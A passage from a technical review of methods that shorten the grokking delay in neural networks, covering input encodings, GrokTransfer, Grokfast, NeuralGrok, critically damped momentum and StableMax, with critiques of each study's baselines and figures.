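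For ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9, which has 55 distinct sums, they calculated that a random training set usually determines the line once it contains about 40% of them. Networks trained on different shares changed their behaviour at about the same point. The theory also gives a speed. If the embeddings move so as to reduce their average violation of the equations, the slowest part of the error shrinks by a factor of e in about

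n = 1/(λ₃η)

steps. Here η is the learning rate of the embeddings and λ₃ is the third-smallest eigenvalue of the matrix that describes the equations. The two smallest are always zero, because shifting or rescaling the whole line breaks no equation. With too few training examples λ₃ is zero as well, and the embeddings never form a line. With more examples it tends to grow, and the time falls.

The predicted times matched the trend in real networks but not the exact values. The toy network has addition built in, and the speed calculation ignores the decoder. The 40% threshold probably does not apply to larger tables, since the number of embeddings grows in proportion to the modulus while the number of sums grows with its square. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied generalised from 30% of the pairs.

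### Encodings of the same task

Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Grok for You*, kept the task fixed and changed the form of the numbers. They trained a three-layer feed-forward network on addition modulo 113, using 25% of the pairs, and gave it each number in one of four encodings:

- One-hot: 113 entries, all zero except for a single 1 that marks the number. This contains nothing about how numbers relate to one another.
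- GPT: 128 values from an OpenAI model that converts text into vectors, which contain general information about the number.
- Binary: the number's seven binary digits.
- Fourier: 14 values, the cosine and sine of 2πka/113 for the frequencies k = 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17. These are coordinates of the kind that Nanda and colleagues found in their trained transformer.

With one-hot and GPT encodings, the network first fitted its training data and then generalised abruptly much later. With binary digits, test accuracy improved continuously, and with Fourier values the network fitted and generalised at the same time.

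Poor settings are unlikely to explain the difference between encodings. Xu, Ni and colleagues searched separately for the initial weight scale, learning rate and weight decay at which each encoding first reached 90% test accuracy. The product of learning rate and weight decay, which sets how fast decay alone shrinks the weights, was 0.01 for the binary, Fourier and GPT encodings and 0.05 for one-hot. The one-hot network therefore still had a delay despite having the fastest decay.

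They conclude that an encoding removes the delay when it contains information about the task. But the two encodings without a delay are also much smaller, using 7 and 14 values per number, while the two with a delay use 113 and 128. Size could therefore explain the difference as well as task information does.

In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) gave each number its own random string of 14 binary digits, a compact encoding that contains no information about order or size. Training and test accuracy on modular addition then rose together, without any regularisation. They attribute this to compact codes making memorisation harder. With one-hot inputs, training can adjust the first layer's response to each number independently. When 113 numbers share 14 digits, the response to each number is a sum of contributions from its digits, so adjusting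 it for one number also changes it for many others.

Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) provide supporting evidence in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, where they induced grokking on algorithmic data by adding input dimensions that contained spurious information.

Compactness cannot be the whole explanation either, because Xu, Ni and colleagues found that modular multiplication still showed the abrupt transition when numbers were written in binary digits. Power and colleagues pointed out that multiplication and addition are almost the same task for a network that receives bare symbols. Every non-zero number modulo a prime is a power of one fixed number, so multiplying two numbers adds their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Apart from zero, multiplication modulo 113 is therefore addition modulo 112 with the numbers renamed.

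The renaming matters once the inputs are binary digits, because a number's digits give little information about its exponent. Multiplication with binary digits is therefore close to addition with seven-digit codes assigned to the numbers in scrambled order. Those codes failed, while the random 14-digit codes of Prieto and colleagues worked. If compactness were all that mattered, the seven-digit codes should have worked at least as well.

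The two experiments differ in other ways that might account for this. Prieto and colleagues normally trained on 40% of the pairs instead of 25%, and seven digits allow only 128 codes for 113 numbers, which may make a scrambled rule hard to compute. Testing random codes of both lengths on both operations, with the same share of the data, would show which explanation is right. There is good evidence that the encoding can remove the delay, but it is less clear which of its properties does so.

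### Do the encodings count against lazy training?

Xu, Ni and colleagues also use their four encodings to argue that lazy training may not be the only cause of grokking. They measured the network's kernel, which compares two inputs by taking the inner product of the gradients of the network's output for each. In lazy training the kernel barely changes. The kernel changed similarly over time with all four encodings, although only two delayed generalisation.

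The conclusion may be right, but this measurement gives it little support. It records the size of the change from each step to the next, which does not show how far the kernel has moved from its starting point, because small changes add up if they are in the same direction and can cancel out if they alternate. The change is also not divided by the size of the kernel, even though the same absolute change is large for a small kernel and negligible for a large one.

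That omission matters because the settings differed between encodings. The initial weight scale was 0.2 for one-hot and 1.3 for GPT. In a three-layer network without bias terms, the kernel grows with the fourth power of this scale, so the GPT kernel would start about 1,800 times larger, other things being equal. The learning rate was also ten times as high for Fourier inputs as for the others, which directly affects the change per step.

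The Fourier result would not contradict the lazy-training account, even with a better measure. Kumar and colleagues expect a delay only when the initial features suit the task badly. Fourier inputs already suit it, so a lazy network could generalise from them immediately. The one-hot networks are more relevant because they still had a delay after Xu, Ni and colleagues tuned the initial weight scale, and smaller initial weights should make training less lazy. But they chose the scale at which the networks generalised soonest, without checking whether training was still lazy at that scale. A more direct test would measure how far each network's kernel moves from its initial value during the delay, relative to the initial kernel's size.

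### GrokTransfer

A good encoding is hard to choose without knowing the task, as the failure of binary digits on multiplication shows. Xu, Ni and colleagues therefore obtain one by training a smaller network. Their method, GrokTransfer, has three steps:

1. Train a small, weak network on the same training set until its test accuracy is well above chance, and take its embedding table A. For modular addition in their feed-forward experiments, A has 113 rows of four values, one row for each number.
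2. Choose a random matrix B with four rows and 128 columns, and set the large target network's embedding to the product AB. Each number now has 128 values, all of them weighted sums of its original four.
3. Train the target network on the same training set, adjusting A and B along with its other weights.

The product of A and B restricts the target network throughout training, because A and B together have only 964 adjustable values, compared with 14,464 in an ordinary embedding of this size. Compactness could therefore explain the benefit again, regardless of what the weak network had learned.

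An experiment on modular addition counts against this. Xu, Ni and colleagues took the weak network's embedding at eight points between epochs 100 and 2,000 and trained a target network from each for 10,000 epochs. The better the weak network was performing when they took the embedding, the better the target performed. Only embeddings from a weak network that had already grokked led to near-perfect test accuracy with little delay. All eight embeddings had the same compact form, so that form alone was not enough to produce this result.

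#### A worked case

The method is easiest to follow on the XOR task, for which the paper also proves a theorem. Each input has 80,000 coordinates. The first two, the signal, are each 1 or −1, and the correct label is their product. The remaining 79,998 are noise, each 0.05 or −0.05, and together they form a vector about ten times as long as the signal. With only 400 training examples, a network can use each example's noise to memorise its label. A network with 2,048 hidden neurons memorised the training labels by epoch 5 but began to generalise only around epoch 80.

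The weak network has three hidden neurons, and no setting of its weights can exceed 75% accuracy. Changing the sign of the second coordinate of any input x gives another input, x′. The inputs x and −x have one label, and x′ and −x′ have the other. Each neuron uses the ReLU function, which outputs zero for negative values, so it can be active for x or −x but not both. Labelling x and −x correctly therefore takes at least two neurons that push the output towards their label, and labelling x′ and −x′ correctly takes at least two others that push it the opposite way. With only three neurons, the network mislabels at least one of the four inputs.

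In training, the three-neuron network reached about 75%. Its neurons had learned three of the four directions that matter, which are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) in the first two coordinates. Suppose they learned (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, −1). Ignoring the noise, they then convert the inputs as follows:

| First two coordinates | Label | Three new coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | (0, 0, −2) |
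| (−1, −1) | 1 | (0, 0, 2) |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | (2, −2, 0) |
| (1, −1) | −1 | (−2, 2, 0) |

The weak network cannot label all four groups correctly, but its three coordinates keep the groups well apart, so a larger network can use them to label every group correctly. The weak network can be too small, however. When Xu, Ni and colleagues used a single neuron, inputs with each label fell on both sides of zero, and the larger network could not separate the two labels.

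The theorem concerns a wide target network that receives these three coordinates. With n training examples and p input coordinates, it states that after a single step of gradient descent the target classifies every training example correctly and has a test error of at most exp(−Ω(log² n)), a bound that falls faster than any fixed power of 1/n. This holds with probability at least 1 − O(1/n²), under five assumptions:

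- The noise per coordinate, ε, is at most (n/(p log³ n))^(1/4). For this example the limit is about 0.069, and ε is 0.05.
- The noise part of the transferred weights has a norm of at most a constant times ε√(p/n).
- The target's initial weights are small, at most a constant times log^(−3/2) n.
- The step size is large enough to change those weights substantially but not so large as to overwhelm them.
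- The target has at least 2 log³ n hidden neurons, which is about 430 here.

The proof also fixes the embedding and the output weights, so that only the middle layer learns. Its main limitation is that it assumes the weak network has already found three of the four directions with little noise, which Xu, Ni and colleagues observed in experiments but did not prove. The theorem therefore shows that the target can learn immediately from a good embedding, but not that the weak network will produce one.

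The weak network also has a delay, since its test accuracy rose only around epoch 100. Counting both networks, GrokTransfer takes at least as many epochs here as ordinary training. It saves computation because the delay occurs in a network with three neurons instead of 2,048, and 100 epochs of the small network need fewer operations than one epoch of the large one.

#### Results and total cost

GrokTransfer also nearly removed the abrupt transition in feed-forward networks on modular addition and multiplication. It worked on a parity task too, in which the label is the product of three out of 40 inputs, each 1 or −1, even though the weak network had reached only 70% test accuracy when its weights were transferred.

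The embedding can even be transferred to a different type of network. Xu, Ni and colleagues took an embedding from a small feed-forward network that had reached 30% test accuracy on modular addition and used it in an eight-layer transformer, which then generalised with little delay. Training both networks took 73.9 seconds (2.8 for the small network and 71.1 for the transformer), which was 5.3 times faster than the 392.7 seconds the same transformer took without the transfer.

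They also estimate a tenfold saving in arithmetic operations, but this is based on rounded figures of 1,000 and 10,000 epochs, so the measured time is more reliable. Neither figure includes the search for good settings. The published ranges for initial scale, learning rate and weight decay allow 1,152 combinations, and GrokTransfer also requires configuring a second network and choosing when to stop training it.

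In a two-layer transformer, the delay between 95% training accuracy and 95% test accuracy was 46 epochs with GrokTransfer and 1,119 with Grokfast, the method of Lee and colleagues. The delay excludes the time the target model takes to fit its training data and the roughly 2,000 epochs spent training the weak network, so the 24-fold difference does not measure the overall speedup.

### Reusing networks that have already generalised

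GrokTransfer needs a partial solution to the task, from a network that takes much less compute to train, but some other methods need a complete solution. In *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023) use a mask that switches off most of a network's connections. According to Xu, Ni and colleagues, applying the right mask during training nearly eliminates the gap between memorisation and generalisation. But finding that mask requires first training the same network, from the same initial weights, until it generalises, so total training time rises. The result is evidence that a suitable set of connections can remove most of the delay, but the method is not a practical way to speed up training.

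In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers on one operation modulo 97 until the models generalised. They then copied either the embedding or the layers between input and output into a new network, froze the copied part, and trained the rest on a different operation. They used three seeds and up to 300,000 steps per run.

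Embeddings transferred from addition sped up generalisation on subtraction, and those from subtraction did the same for addition. Embeddings from multiplication prevented generalisation on both, even when 90% of the pairs were used for training. For more complicated operations, the table gives the smallest share of the pairs from which the network generalised.

| Operation | No transfer | Embedding from addition | Embedding from multiplication | Inner layers from multiplication |
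|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a + b | 50% | 30% | none | 30% |
| ab + b | 50% | none | 40% | 30% |
| a² − b | 40% | 40% | none | 30% |
| (a + b)³ | 30% | 30% | none | none |
| a³ + ab | 90% | none | none | none |

Transfer often helped with expressions close to the original operation, but a poorly matched transferred part could stop a network from learning a task it would have learned without transfer. The method therefore needs a solved task, its data, and a way to tell whether the two tasks are similar enough.

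Furuta and colleagues interpret these successes and failures as signs of which operations share representations or algorithms. However, when they put a new embedding and output layer around the inner layers of a transformer trained on subtraction, the transfer failed even for subtraction. A failed transfer therefore does not show that two tasks need different algorithms.

They also tried mixing tasks during training, which requires extra data but doesn't require a network that has already generalised. A network trained only on a² + ab + b² needed 80% of the pairs to generalise. Training on a² + b² and (a + b)² as well helped the network generalise from 30%. However, mixing addition, subtraction and multiplication required more data than each did alone.

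### A faster learning rate for the embeddings

Researchers can also speed up a network's own representation learning without using an earlier solution. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues gave the embeddings and the decoder of their toy network separate learning rates, each between 0.00001 and 0.01. When the decoder learned quickly and the embeddings slowly, the network memorised the training data before the embeddings became orderly. It eventually generalised with fast embeddings and a very slow decoder, but the decoder took a long time to learn. The best results came when the embeddings learned moderately faster than the decoder.

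Restraining the decoder in other ways had a similar effect. In a transformer trained on addition modulo 53, applying weight decay only to the decoder made generalisation happen considerably earlier. So did dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step. With enough dropout, the transformer generalised in under 1,000 steps and the delay disappeared.

These results fit the idea that grokking depends on how quickly the embeddings learn relative to the decoder. The dropout result is the most convincing because the total time to generalise was short, not only the delay between fitting the training data and generalising. Slower fitting would also reduce that delay.

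Furuta and colleagues found that transformers could learn addition, subtraction and multiplication even when the embeddings were random and frozen. Orderly embeddings are therefore not strictly necessary, and the later layers must have built whatever representation the task required. Raising the embeddings' learning rate would have no effect in such a network, so any speed-up would have to come from how the other layers learn.

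## Amplifying the slowly changing part of the gradient

Grokfast, a method by Lee and colleagues, changes the gradient in every layer before it reaches the optimiser. It leaves the data and embeddings unchanged and uses no information about the task. It is based on the hypothesis that the quickly varying part of the gradient makes a network fit its training data, while the slowly varying part makes it generalise. If so, amplifying the slow part should shorten the delay. Grokfast is the source of the claimed fiftyfold speed-up, and later methods are often compared with it.

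### How the filter works

Each weight receives a new gradient at every training step. Lee and colleagues treat the sequence of these gradients as a signal, like a sound recording, that contains both slow and fast variations. Averaging over many steps keeps the slow variations and largely cancels the fast ones.

The first version of Grokfast stores the last N gradients and adds a multiple of their mean to the current one:

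ĝₜ = gₜ + κ × (mean of the last N gradients).

Here gₜ is the gradient at step t, κ is the gain, and ĝₜ is what the optimiser receives. The second version replaces the stored gradients with a running average mₜ, which needs only one extra number per weight:

mₜ = α mₜ₋₁ + (1 − α) gₜ

ĝₜ = gₜ + κ mₜ.

The averaging factor α sets how long the average remembers. At 0.98, its memory is about 1/(1 − 0.98), or 50 steps.

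With α = 0.98 and a gain of 2, a gradient that stays at 1 produces an average of 1, so the optimiser receives 1 + 2 × 1 = 3. A gradient that alternates between 1 and −1 produces an average that alternates between about 0.01 and −0.01, so the optimiser receives about 1.02 and −1.02, an increase of only 2% in magnitude. The same formula gives the amplification for gradients that rise and fall at speeds in between.

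| Behaviour of the gradient | Amplification |
|---|---|
| Changes sign every step | 1.02 |
| Completes a cycle every 10 steps | 1.02 |
| Completes a cycle every 100 steps | 1.34 |
| Completes a cycle every 1,000 steps | 2.88 |
| Constant | 3.00 |

At these settings, then, the filter mainly amplifies variations that last for hundreds of steps.

Ordinary momentum also keeps a running average of gradients, but it uses that average to update the weights. Grokfast adds the average to the current gradient and passes the sum to the optimiser, which may then apply its own momentum. In the main experiments, Adam applied momentum with an averaging factor of 0.9, which averages over about the last 10 steps. Lee and colleagues note that their formula most closely resembles Nesterov's momentum, a variant that also combines the current gradient with an average but does so inside the optimiser.

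### Where the factor of fifty comes from

The main experiment used a two-layer transformer trained on multiplication modulo 97 with Adam, a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 512 examples. Lee and colleagues tried 28 combinations of gain and window length for the version with stored gradients, and a gain of 5 with a window of 100 steps worked best. The table gives the number of steps until test accuracy reached 95%.

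| Training method | Steps | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no weight decay | 39,890 | 1 |
| Filter from the start | 2,940 | 13.6 |
| Filter from step 500, after fitting | 1,920 | 20.8 |
| Average alone from step 500 | did not converge | none |
| Filter from the start, weight decay 0.01 | 790 | 50.5 |
| Running-average filter, weight decay 0.005 | 910 | 43.8 |

The filter alone made the network generalise 13.6 times sooner, measured in training steps. Adding weight decay made it a further 3.7 times faster, for the headline speedup of fifty. Each step in the combined run took longer, so elapsed time fell only by a factor of 20.5.

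The running-average version avoids most of this overhead. It took slightly more steps than the version that stores gradients, but each step took as long as in ordinary training, so elapsed time fell by the same factor as the number of steps, 43.8 (from 5,984 seconds to 137). It raised graphics memory use from 290 to 294 megabytes, whereas storing the gradients raised it to 458.

Starting the filter only after the network had fitted its training data worked better than using it throughout. This is consistent with the hypothesis, since the slow part of the gradient should matter most once fitting is over. The failure of training on the average alone is less consistent with it. If the slow part produces generalisation and the fast part produces fitting, a network that has already fitted its data should be able to continue training on the slow part alone.

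Lee and colleagues conclude that faster grokking needs both the averaged gradient and the current one. However, the current gradient may help simply by correcting for an out-of-date average. The mean of the last 100 gradients reflects the network as it was about 50 steps earlier, on average, and following old gradients can make training overshoot. A test could compare averages over different windows, each used alone, with the learning rate tuned for each.

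### The baseline without weight decay

The unfiltered network, which took 39,890 steps to generalise, was trained without weight decay, while the filtered one, which took 790, was trained with it. The fiftyfold speedup therefore reflects the combined effect of the filter and weight decay. Weight decay alone shortens the delay in many set-ups, so it might produce some of the improvement without a filter.

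Lee and colleagues partly anticipated this by training with the same weight decay and no filter. Training became unstable, so by their account the filter and the weight decay work better together than apart. But a decay that is too strong for the unfiltered network is not a fair baseline either, and a more useful comparison would use the best decay for each method.

Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *NeuralGrok*, come closer to this comparison. They trained two-layer transformers on half of the pairs. They set weight decay to 0.001 because 0.01 stopped the unfiltered networks from learning, and they ran Grokfast with the settings Lee and colleagues recommended. The table gives the number of steps needed to reach 95% test accuracy on four operations modulo 97.

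| Operation | No filter | Stored-gradient filter | Running-average filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 1,650 | 1,780 | 1,820 |
| a − b | 4,330 | 2,990 | 1,340 |
| a × b | 1,280 | 1,150 | 1,400 |
| a² − b | 4,820 | 3,830 | 2,730 |

On multiplication, the task with the reported fifty-fold speed-up, one version of Grokfast was 11% faster than the baseline and the other was slower. On addition, both were slower. The largest speed-up was about 3.2-fold, on subtraction. The unfiltered network with a little weight decay needed 1,280 steps for multiplication, about a thirtieth of the 39,890 that Lee and colleagues reported without decay. The two set-ups may differ in other details, but a gap that large suggests the lack of weight decay considerably inflated the original speed-up.

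These times mark only when test accuracy first crossed the threshold, so they make two of the three methods look better than they were. With no filter and with the running-average filter, test accuracy later swung between nearly 100% and below 5%. With the stored-gradient filter, it stayed high.

In *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, Howe (2026) tested the running-average filter against a stronger baseline. The network was a one-layer transformer trained on 30% of the pairs in addition modulo 97, using AdamW with a weight decay of 1. Howe counted a network as generalising only when test accuracy stayed at 95% or more for three evaluations in a row. The median time to generalise was 19,950 epochs without the filter (ten seeds) and 16,150 with it (five seeds). Between runs with the same seed, the filtered network typically took 0.77 times as long,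 a speed-up of about 1.3 times.

Howe did not tune the filter, so a better setting might have had a larger effect. Howe also computed each gradient from the whole training set, whereas Lee and colleagues used random batches, which add fast variations to the gradient. The filter amplifies slow variations and barely amplifies fast ones, so it has less noise to counteract when each gradient comes from the whole set.

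An informal online comparison extended the objection by testing Grokfast against a delayed weight penalty. It used Lee and colleagues' code and added 0.01 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss once training accuracy had reached 99%. With both methods tuned, the delayed penalty beat Grokfast on modular addition and subtraction and tied with it on multiplication. Grokfast failed altogether on division, though the test allowed only 2,000 steps. Test accuracy was unstable after the penalty took effect, and the comparison mentions several seeds without giving their individual results. It justifies a controlled test of delayed penalties but cannot establish a ranking, and the objection to the baseline doesn't depend on it.

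#### Why the filter and weight decay might work together

The size of the weight decay helps explain its effect. In AdamW, a decay of 0.01 with a learning rate of 0.001 would shrink the weights by less than 1% in 790 steps, too little to matter much. But Lee and colleagues list plain Adam for this task. If they applied the decay as a penalty in the loss, the penalty made up most of the gradient once the network had fitted its data. Adam can turn even a weak gradient into nearly full-size steps.

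This would also explain why a weight decay of 0.01 was too strong without the filter. The weights shrink at almost full speed, and the gradient is too small to counteract this. In Lee and colleagues' code, the filter amplifies the gradient before Adam adds the penalty, so a persistent gradient becomes stronger relative to the decay and the network can tolerate more decay.

In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) found a similar balance in networks trained with Adam and a penalty of this kind, where a neuron stays in use only if its gradient is large relative to the decay. They did not test Grokfast, so its connection with this balance is a conjecture. If it is right, Grokfast should lose part of its benefit with AdamW, which applies the decay separately from the gradient. Howe's small speed-up with AdamW is consistent with this.

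### Images, reviews and molecules

Lee and colleagues also applied the running-average filter to three tasks from *Omnigrok*, using small datasets and, as in that work, enlarged initial weights.

On MNIST, a network trained on 1,000 images reached the accuracy threshold after 2,001 steps instead of 44,022, a 22-fold speed-up. Final accuracy rose from 89.8% to 91.2%. The published table gives the threshold as 95%, which can't be right if the final accuracy was 91.2%.

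The filter is also unlikely to have caused most of this speed-up. Its gain was only 0.1, so it could amplify even a constant gradient by at most 10%. The listed settings also include a weight decay of 2. The initial weights were eight times the usual size, and with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.001, that decay alone would bring them back to the usual size in ln 8 / 0.002, or about 1,040 steps. The network generalised after 2,001 steps, which is the same order of magnitude. If the baseline had a much weaker decay, that difference could explain nearly all of the speed-up.

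In *GrokAlign* (2025), which compares methods on MNIST over ten random initialisations, Grokfast helped somewhat with a squared-error loss and was ineffective with cross-entropy.

The other two results concern the networks' best performance rather than how soon they reached it. On film reviews from IMDb, the best validation accuracy rose from 84% to 90%. Lee and colleagues used 1,000 reviews and kept a quarter of them for validation, so the improvement is about 15 reviews. On QM9, a collection of small molecules, the network had to predict a physical property from 50 training examples, and the lowest validation loss fell from 0.0066 to 0.0035. Both experiments suggest that the modified training can find better solutions when data are scarce. But Lee and colleagues combined the filter with a weight decay of 10 on IMDb and 0.01 on QM9, so it is again uncertain how much the filter itself contributed.

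### Is the slow part the part that generalises?

To support their method, Lee and colleagues prove that filtering the gradients has the same effect as filtering the weight changes when the optimiser is linear, as gradient descent is with or without momentum. A linear optimiser computes each weight change as a weighted sum of present and past gradients. The filter also takes a weighted sum of present and past values, and two such operations give the same result in either order.

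The theorem doesn't show that slow changes lead to generalisation. It also treats the sequence of gradients as fixed, although in training each gradient depends on the earlier weight changes. It doesn't cover Adam, the optimiser Lee and colleagues used for the main experiment, because Adam divides each weight's average gradient by the square root of its average squared gradient.

Because of this division, the filter used with Adam speeds up weights whose slow gradient is small compared with the noise and does little for the others. If a weight's gradient is constant, the filter triples it, but Adam's divisor also triples, so the weight moves at the same speed as before. If the gradient also contains random noise ten times as large as the constant part, the filter triples the constant part but raises the noise by only about 6%. Adam's divisor then barely grows, and the weight drifts about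 2.7 times faster.

The calculation also limits how much of the speed-up the hypothesis can explain. With a gain of 5, the filter amplifies a constant gradient sixfold. If it only moved the network faster along the same path, the time to generalise should fall by a factor of six at most, but it fell by a factor of 13.6. Chance may account for some of the difference, since delays vary so much between seeds, but the filter probably also changes the path.

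Lee and colleagues' measurements of the weights support the same conclusion. Over five runs, the networks trained with Grokfast finished much closer to their initial weights than the baseline networks did. The paper reports that they were 16 times closer, but that figure needs correcting because the distances behind it cannot be ordinary distances. For the Grokfast networks, the reported distances are 7.7 from the initial weights to the weights at step 500, 15.3 from there to the final weights, and 35.8 from the initial weights to the final ones. If these were ordinary distances, the last could not exceed the sum of the first two, which is 23.0. They are consistent with squared distances, in which case the Grokfast networks finished about four times closer.

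The baseline networks' weights also had much longer to move, because Lee and colleagues recorded the final weights of these networks at step 300,000, long after test accuracy had crossed 95%. It would be fairer to compare both sets of networks when they first reach the same test accuracy.

Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, tested whether the slow part of the gradient could signal that generalisation was near. Golwala computed the running average with a factor of 0.99 but did not add it to the gradient, so training was unaffected. The signal was the point at which the size of the average fell to half of what it had been at step 3,000. In eight runs on multiplication modulo 97, each with a different seed, the signal came about 2,000 steps before generalisation in three runs and between 300 and 6,500 steps after it in the other five.

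A reliable signal would have supported the hypothesis, but the lack of one is only weak evidence against it, because Golwala measured the size of the average but not its direction, and used an arbitrary threshold of one half. A stronger test would split the gradient into slow and fast parts during the delay and measure how much a small step along each changes the test loss.

### Learning how to change the gradient

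Grokfast fixes in advance which part of the gradient to amplify, whereas NeuralGrok, a method by Zhou and colleagues, learns how to change the gradient. It sets aside one fiftieth of the training data, or about 94 equations when half of a modulo-97 table is available for training. The main network trains on the rest, and a second, small network, called the neural amplifier, learns to change the main network's gradients so that the loss on the reserved equations falls.

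At each step the amplifier gives every entry of the gradient a positive weight. It multiplies each entry by its weight and rescales the result to a fixed length:

g′ = c (p · g) / ‖p · g‖.

Here g is the original gradient, p is the list of weights, the multiplication is entry by entry, and c is the chosen length, normally 1. The amplifier itself learns as follows:

1. Copy the main network and compute its gradient on a batch of training examples.
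2. Transform that gradient with the amplifier and let the copy take one step of gradient descent.
3. Compute the copy's loss on the reserved equations.
4. Trace this loss back through the step to the amplifier's own weights, and adjust them to reduce it.

Zhou and colleagues did this after every fourth training step, except on their hardest task, where they did it after every step. NeuralGrok reached 95% test accuracy in 900 steps on addition, 1,467 on subtraction, 918 on multiplication and 1,845 on a² − b. It was 1.4 to 3 times faster than the unfiltered baseline. Grokfast's running-average version was slightly faster than NeuralGrok on subtraction, at 1,340 steps.

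The hardest task was ac + bd − e modulo 7, with a four-layer transformer. NeuralGrok needed 1,896 steps, and the stored-gradient version of Grokfast needed 8,853. Neither the baseline nor the running-average version of Grokfast learned the task within a million steps.

Rescaling the gradient could also have contributed to these gains, alongside the learned weights. When Zhou and colleagues removed the amplifier and only rescaled each gradient to a fixed length, training became stable and the network also learned the hardest task. Once the network fits the training data, the original gradient is very small, so rescaling it to a fixed length makes it much stronger relative to weight decay. Isolating the amplifier's contribution would require comparing it with rescaling alone on every task, with the best value of c for each.

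NeuralGrok also gives little support to the idea of slow and fast gradients. In the published code, the amplifier processes each gradient entry separately, using only its current value. It stores nothing from earlier steps, so it cannot distinguish a slowly varying gradient from a fast one. It can learn only rules such as giving more weight to large entries than to small ones.

Reserving these equations has little effect here, because half of the table is well above the minimum these tasks need, and setting aside a fiftieth of that half removes only one percentage point of the table. Near the minimum, where Power and colleagues found that every point matters, the effect could be large.

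The extra computation is probably the larger drawback. The amplifier has to process one gradient entry for every weight in the main network at every step, and training it requires extra passes through a copy of that network. Zhou and colleagues compare the methods by number of training steps, so the saving in elapsed time could be much smaller or absent. A trained amplifier is also of little use on other tasks. When they applied amplifiers trained on other operations to subtraction, a clear delay remained.

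### Critically damped momentum

In *Fast Generalization after Interpolation via Critically Damped Momentum Optimization*, Muscarnera, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues (2026) model what happens after a network has fitted its data, and use that model to derive a different treatment of slow gradients. Their method, GROKtimizer, trains without weight decay until the network has fitted its data, then switches to gradient descent with weight decay and very long-lasting momentum.

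The model approximates the training loss near the fitted weights as quadratic. As in Xu and colleagues' ridge regression, the loss is flat in some directions. Only weight decay acts in those directions, so plain gradient descent takes about 1/(ηλ) steps to shrink the weights along them.

Momentum makes the weights behave like a mass on a spring with friction. Weight decay is the spring, pulling them towards zero. If there is too much friction they creep back, and if there is too little they overshoot and oscillate. Critical damping is the amount that brings them back fastest without oscillation, and it corresponds to a momentum of

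β = 1 − 2√(λη).

With critical damping, the time falls to about 1/√(ηλ) steps, the square root of the time for plain gradient descent. For modular addition, Muscarnera and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.00001. At those settings, plain gradient descent would need around 100 million steps, while critical damping, with a momentum of 0.9998, needs around 10,000. They also raise the learning rate in the second phase, which shortens the time further.

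A momentum of 0.9998 amplifies a constant gradient 5,000-fold, far more than Grokfast's threefold or sixfold. The weights also move only along the accumulated gradients, as in the Grokfast run that failed to converge. If the method works, slow gradients alone can be enough when the momentum suits the strength of the decay. But the two experiments use different optimisers, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

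The square-root result compares critical damping with plain gradient descent at the same weight decay. Stronger weight decay also shrinks the weights faster. At a learning rate of 0.001, plain gradient descent with a weight decay of 0.1 would shrink them as quickly as critical damping with a weight decay of 0.00001. Critical damping reaches this speed with a much weaker penalty, so the network is less likely to lose its fit to the training data.

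Muscarnera and colleagues report accuracy after a fixed amount of training, not the length of the delay. On addition modulo 31, a feed-forward network trained on half of the pairs for 10,000 epochs averaged 95.1% test accuracy over ten seeds with GROKtimizer, compared with 70.1% with Adam and 0.0% with AdamW. Training took roughly 33 minutes with each method. Giving Adam GROKtimizer's higher learning rate made it unstable, so a higher learning rate alone does not explain the advantage.

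The AdamW result is less informative than it looks because AdamW may have trained with almost no weight decay. The listed decay of 0.00001 would shrink its weights by only about 0.01% over 10,000 steps. With a decay of 1, AdamW generalised in every run of Truong and colleagues' experiments on a larger table. Like the original Grokfast result, this comparison needs a baseline with tuned weight decay. It also did not include Grokfast.

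The method also beat Adam on some real data. On a leukaemia dataset with many gene measurements and few patients, it reached 80.3% test accuracy over five seeds, compared with 57.2% for Adam. On kidney cancer data, it reached 97.5%, compared with 89.9% for Adam. Both experiments used logistic regression, a linear model with fixed features, which is close to the setting of the theory. In a network that must learn new features to generalise, the weights may move far from the point where they first fitted the data, and the quadratic approximation may not hold along the way.

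## Correcting the loss and blocking updates that only scale the outputs

Whereas Grokfast amplifies a part of the gradient that its designers expect to improve generalisation, Prieto and colleagues look for a part that is useless. They argue that after a network has fitted its training data, most of the gradient only makes the network's outputs larger, which lowers the loss without changing any prediction. The growing outputs eventually cause a rounding error that can stop learning before test accuracy has risen. Their loss function, StableMax, deals with the rounding error, while a change to the gradient, ⊥Grad, prevents the growth that causes it.

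### Lower loss without better predictions

Suppose a network gives logits of 2, 0 and 0 to three possible answers, the first of which is correct. Softmax turns these into a probability of 0.787 for the correct answer, and the cross-entropy loss is 0.24. Doubling the logits to 4, 0 and 0 raises the probability to 0.965 and cuts the loss to 0.036, without changing how the network ranks the answers. Once a network gets every training example right, multiplying all its logits by a number above 1 lowers the loss on each one. Prieto and colleagues call lowering the loss this way naive loss minimisation.

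A network can do this just by enlarging its weights. If a network has L layers, ReLU neurons and no bias terms (constants added to each neuron's input), multiplying every weight by a positive number c multiplies every logit by c to the power L. Such a network is called positively homogeneous. With three layers, making the weights 10% larger makes the logits 33% larger.

Prieto and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the weight updates and the weights to see how much of training went into scaling the outputs. The similarity is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It rose soon after the networks fitted their training data, reaching 0.9 in the output layers. In a one-layer transformer, it was highest for the embedding and output matrices.

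An update with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the weights still has a perpendicular component 44% as long as the full update, because √(1 − 0.9²) is about 0.44. For steps of a given length, alignment alone would therefore slow all other changes by a factor of only about 2.3. A much longer delay needs other causes, and the scaling may provide them. Larger logits shrink the perpendicular part of the gradient too, and a step of the same length turns larger weights through a smaller angle.

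### Why 32-bit arithmetic fails at a margin of 16.6

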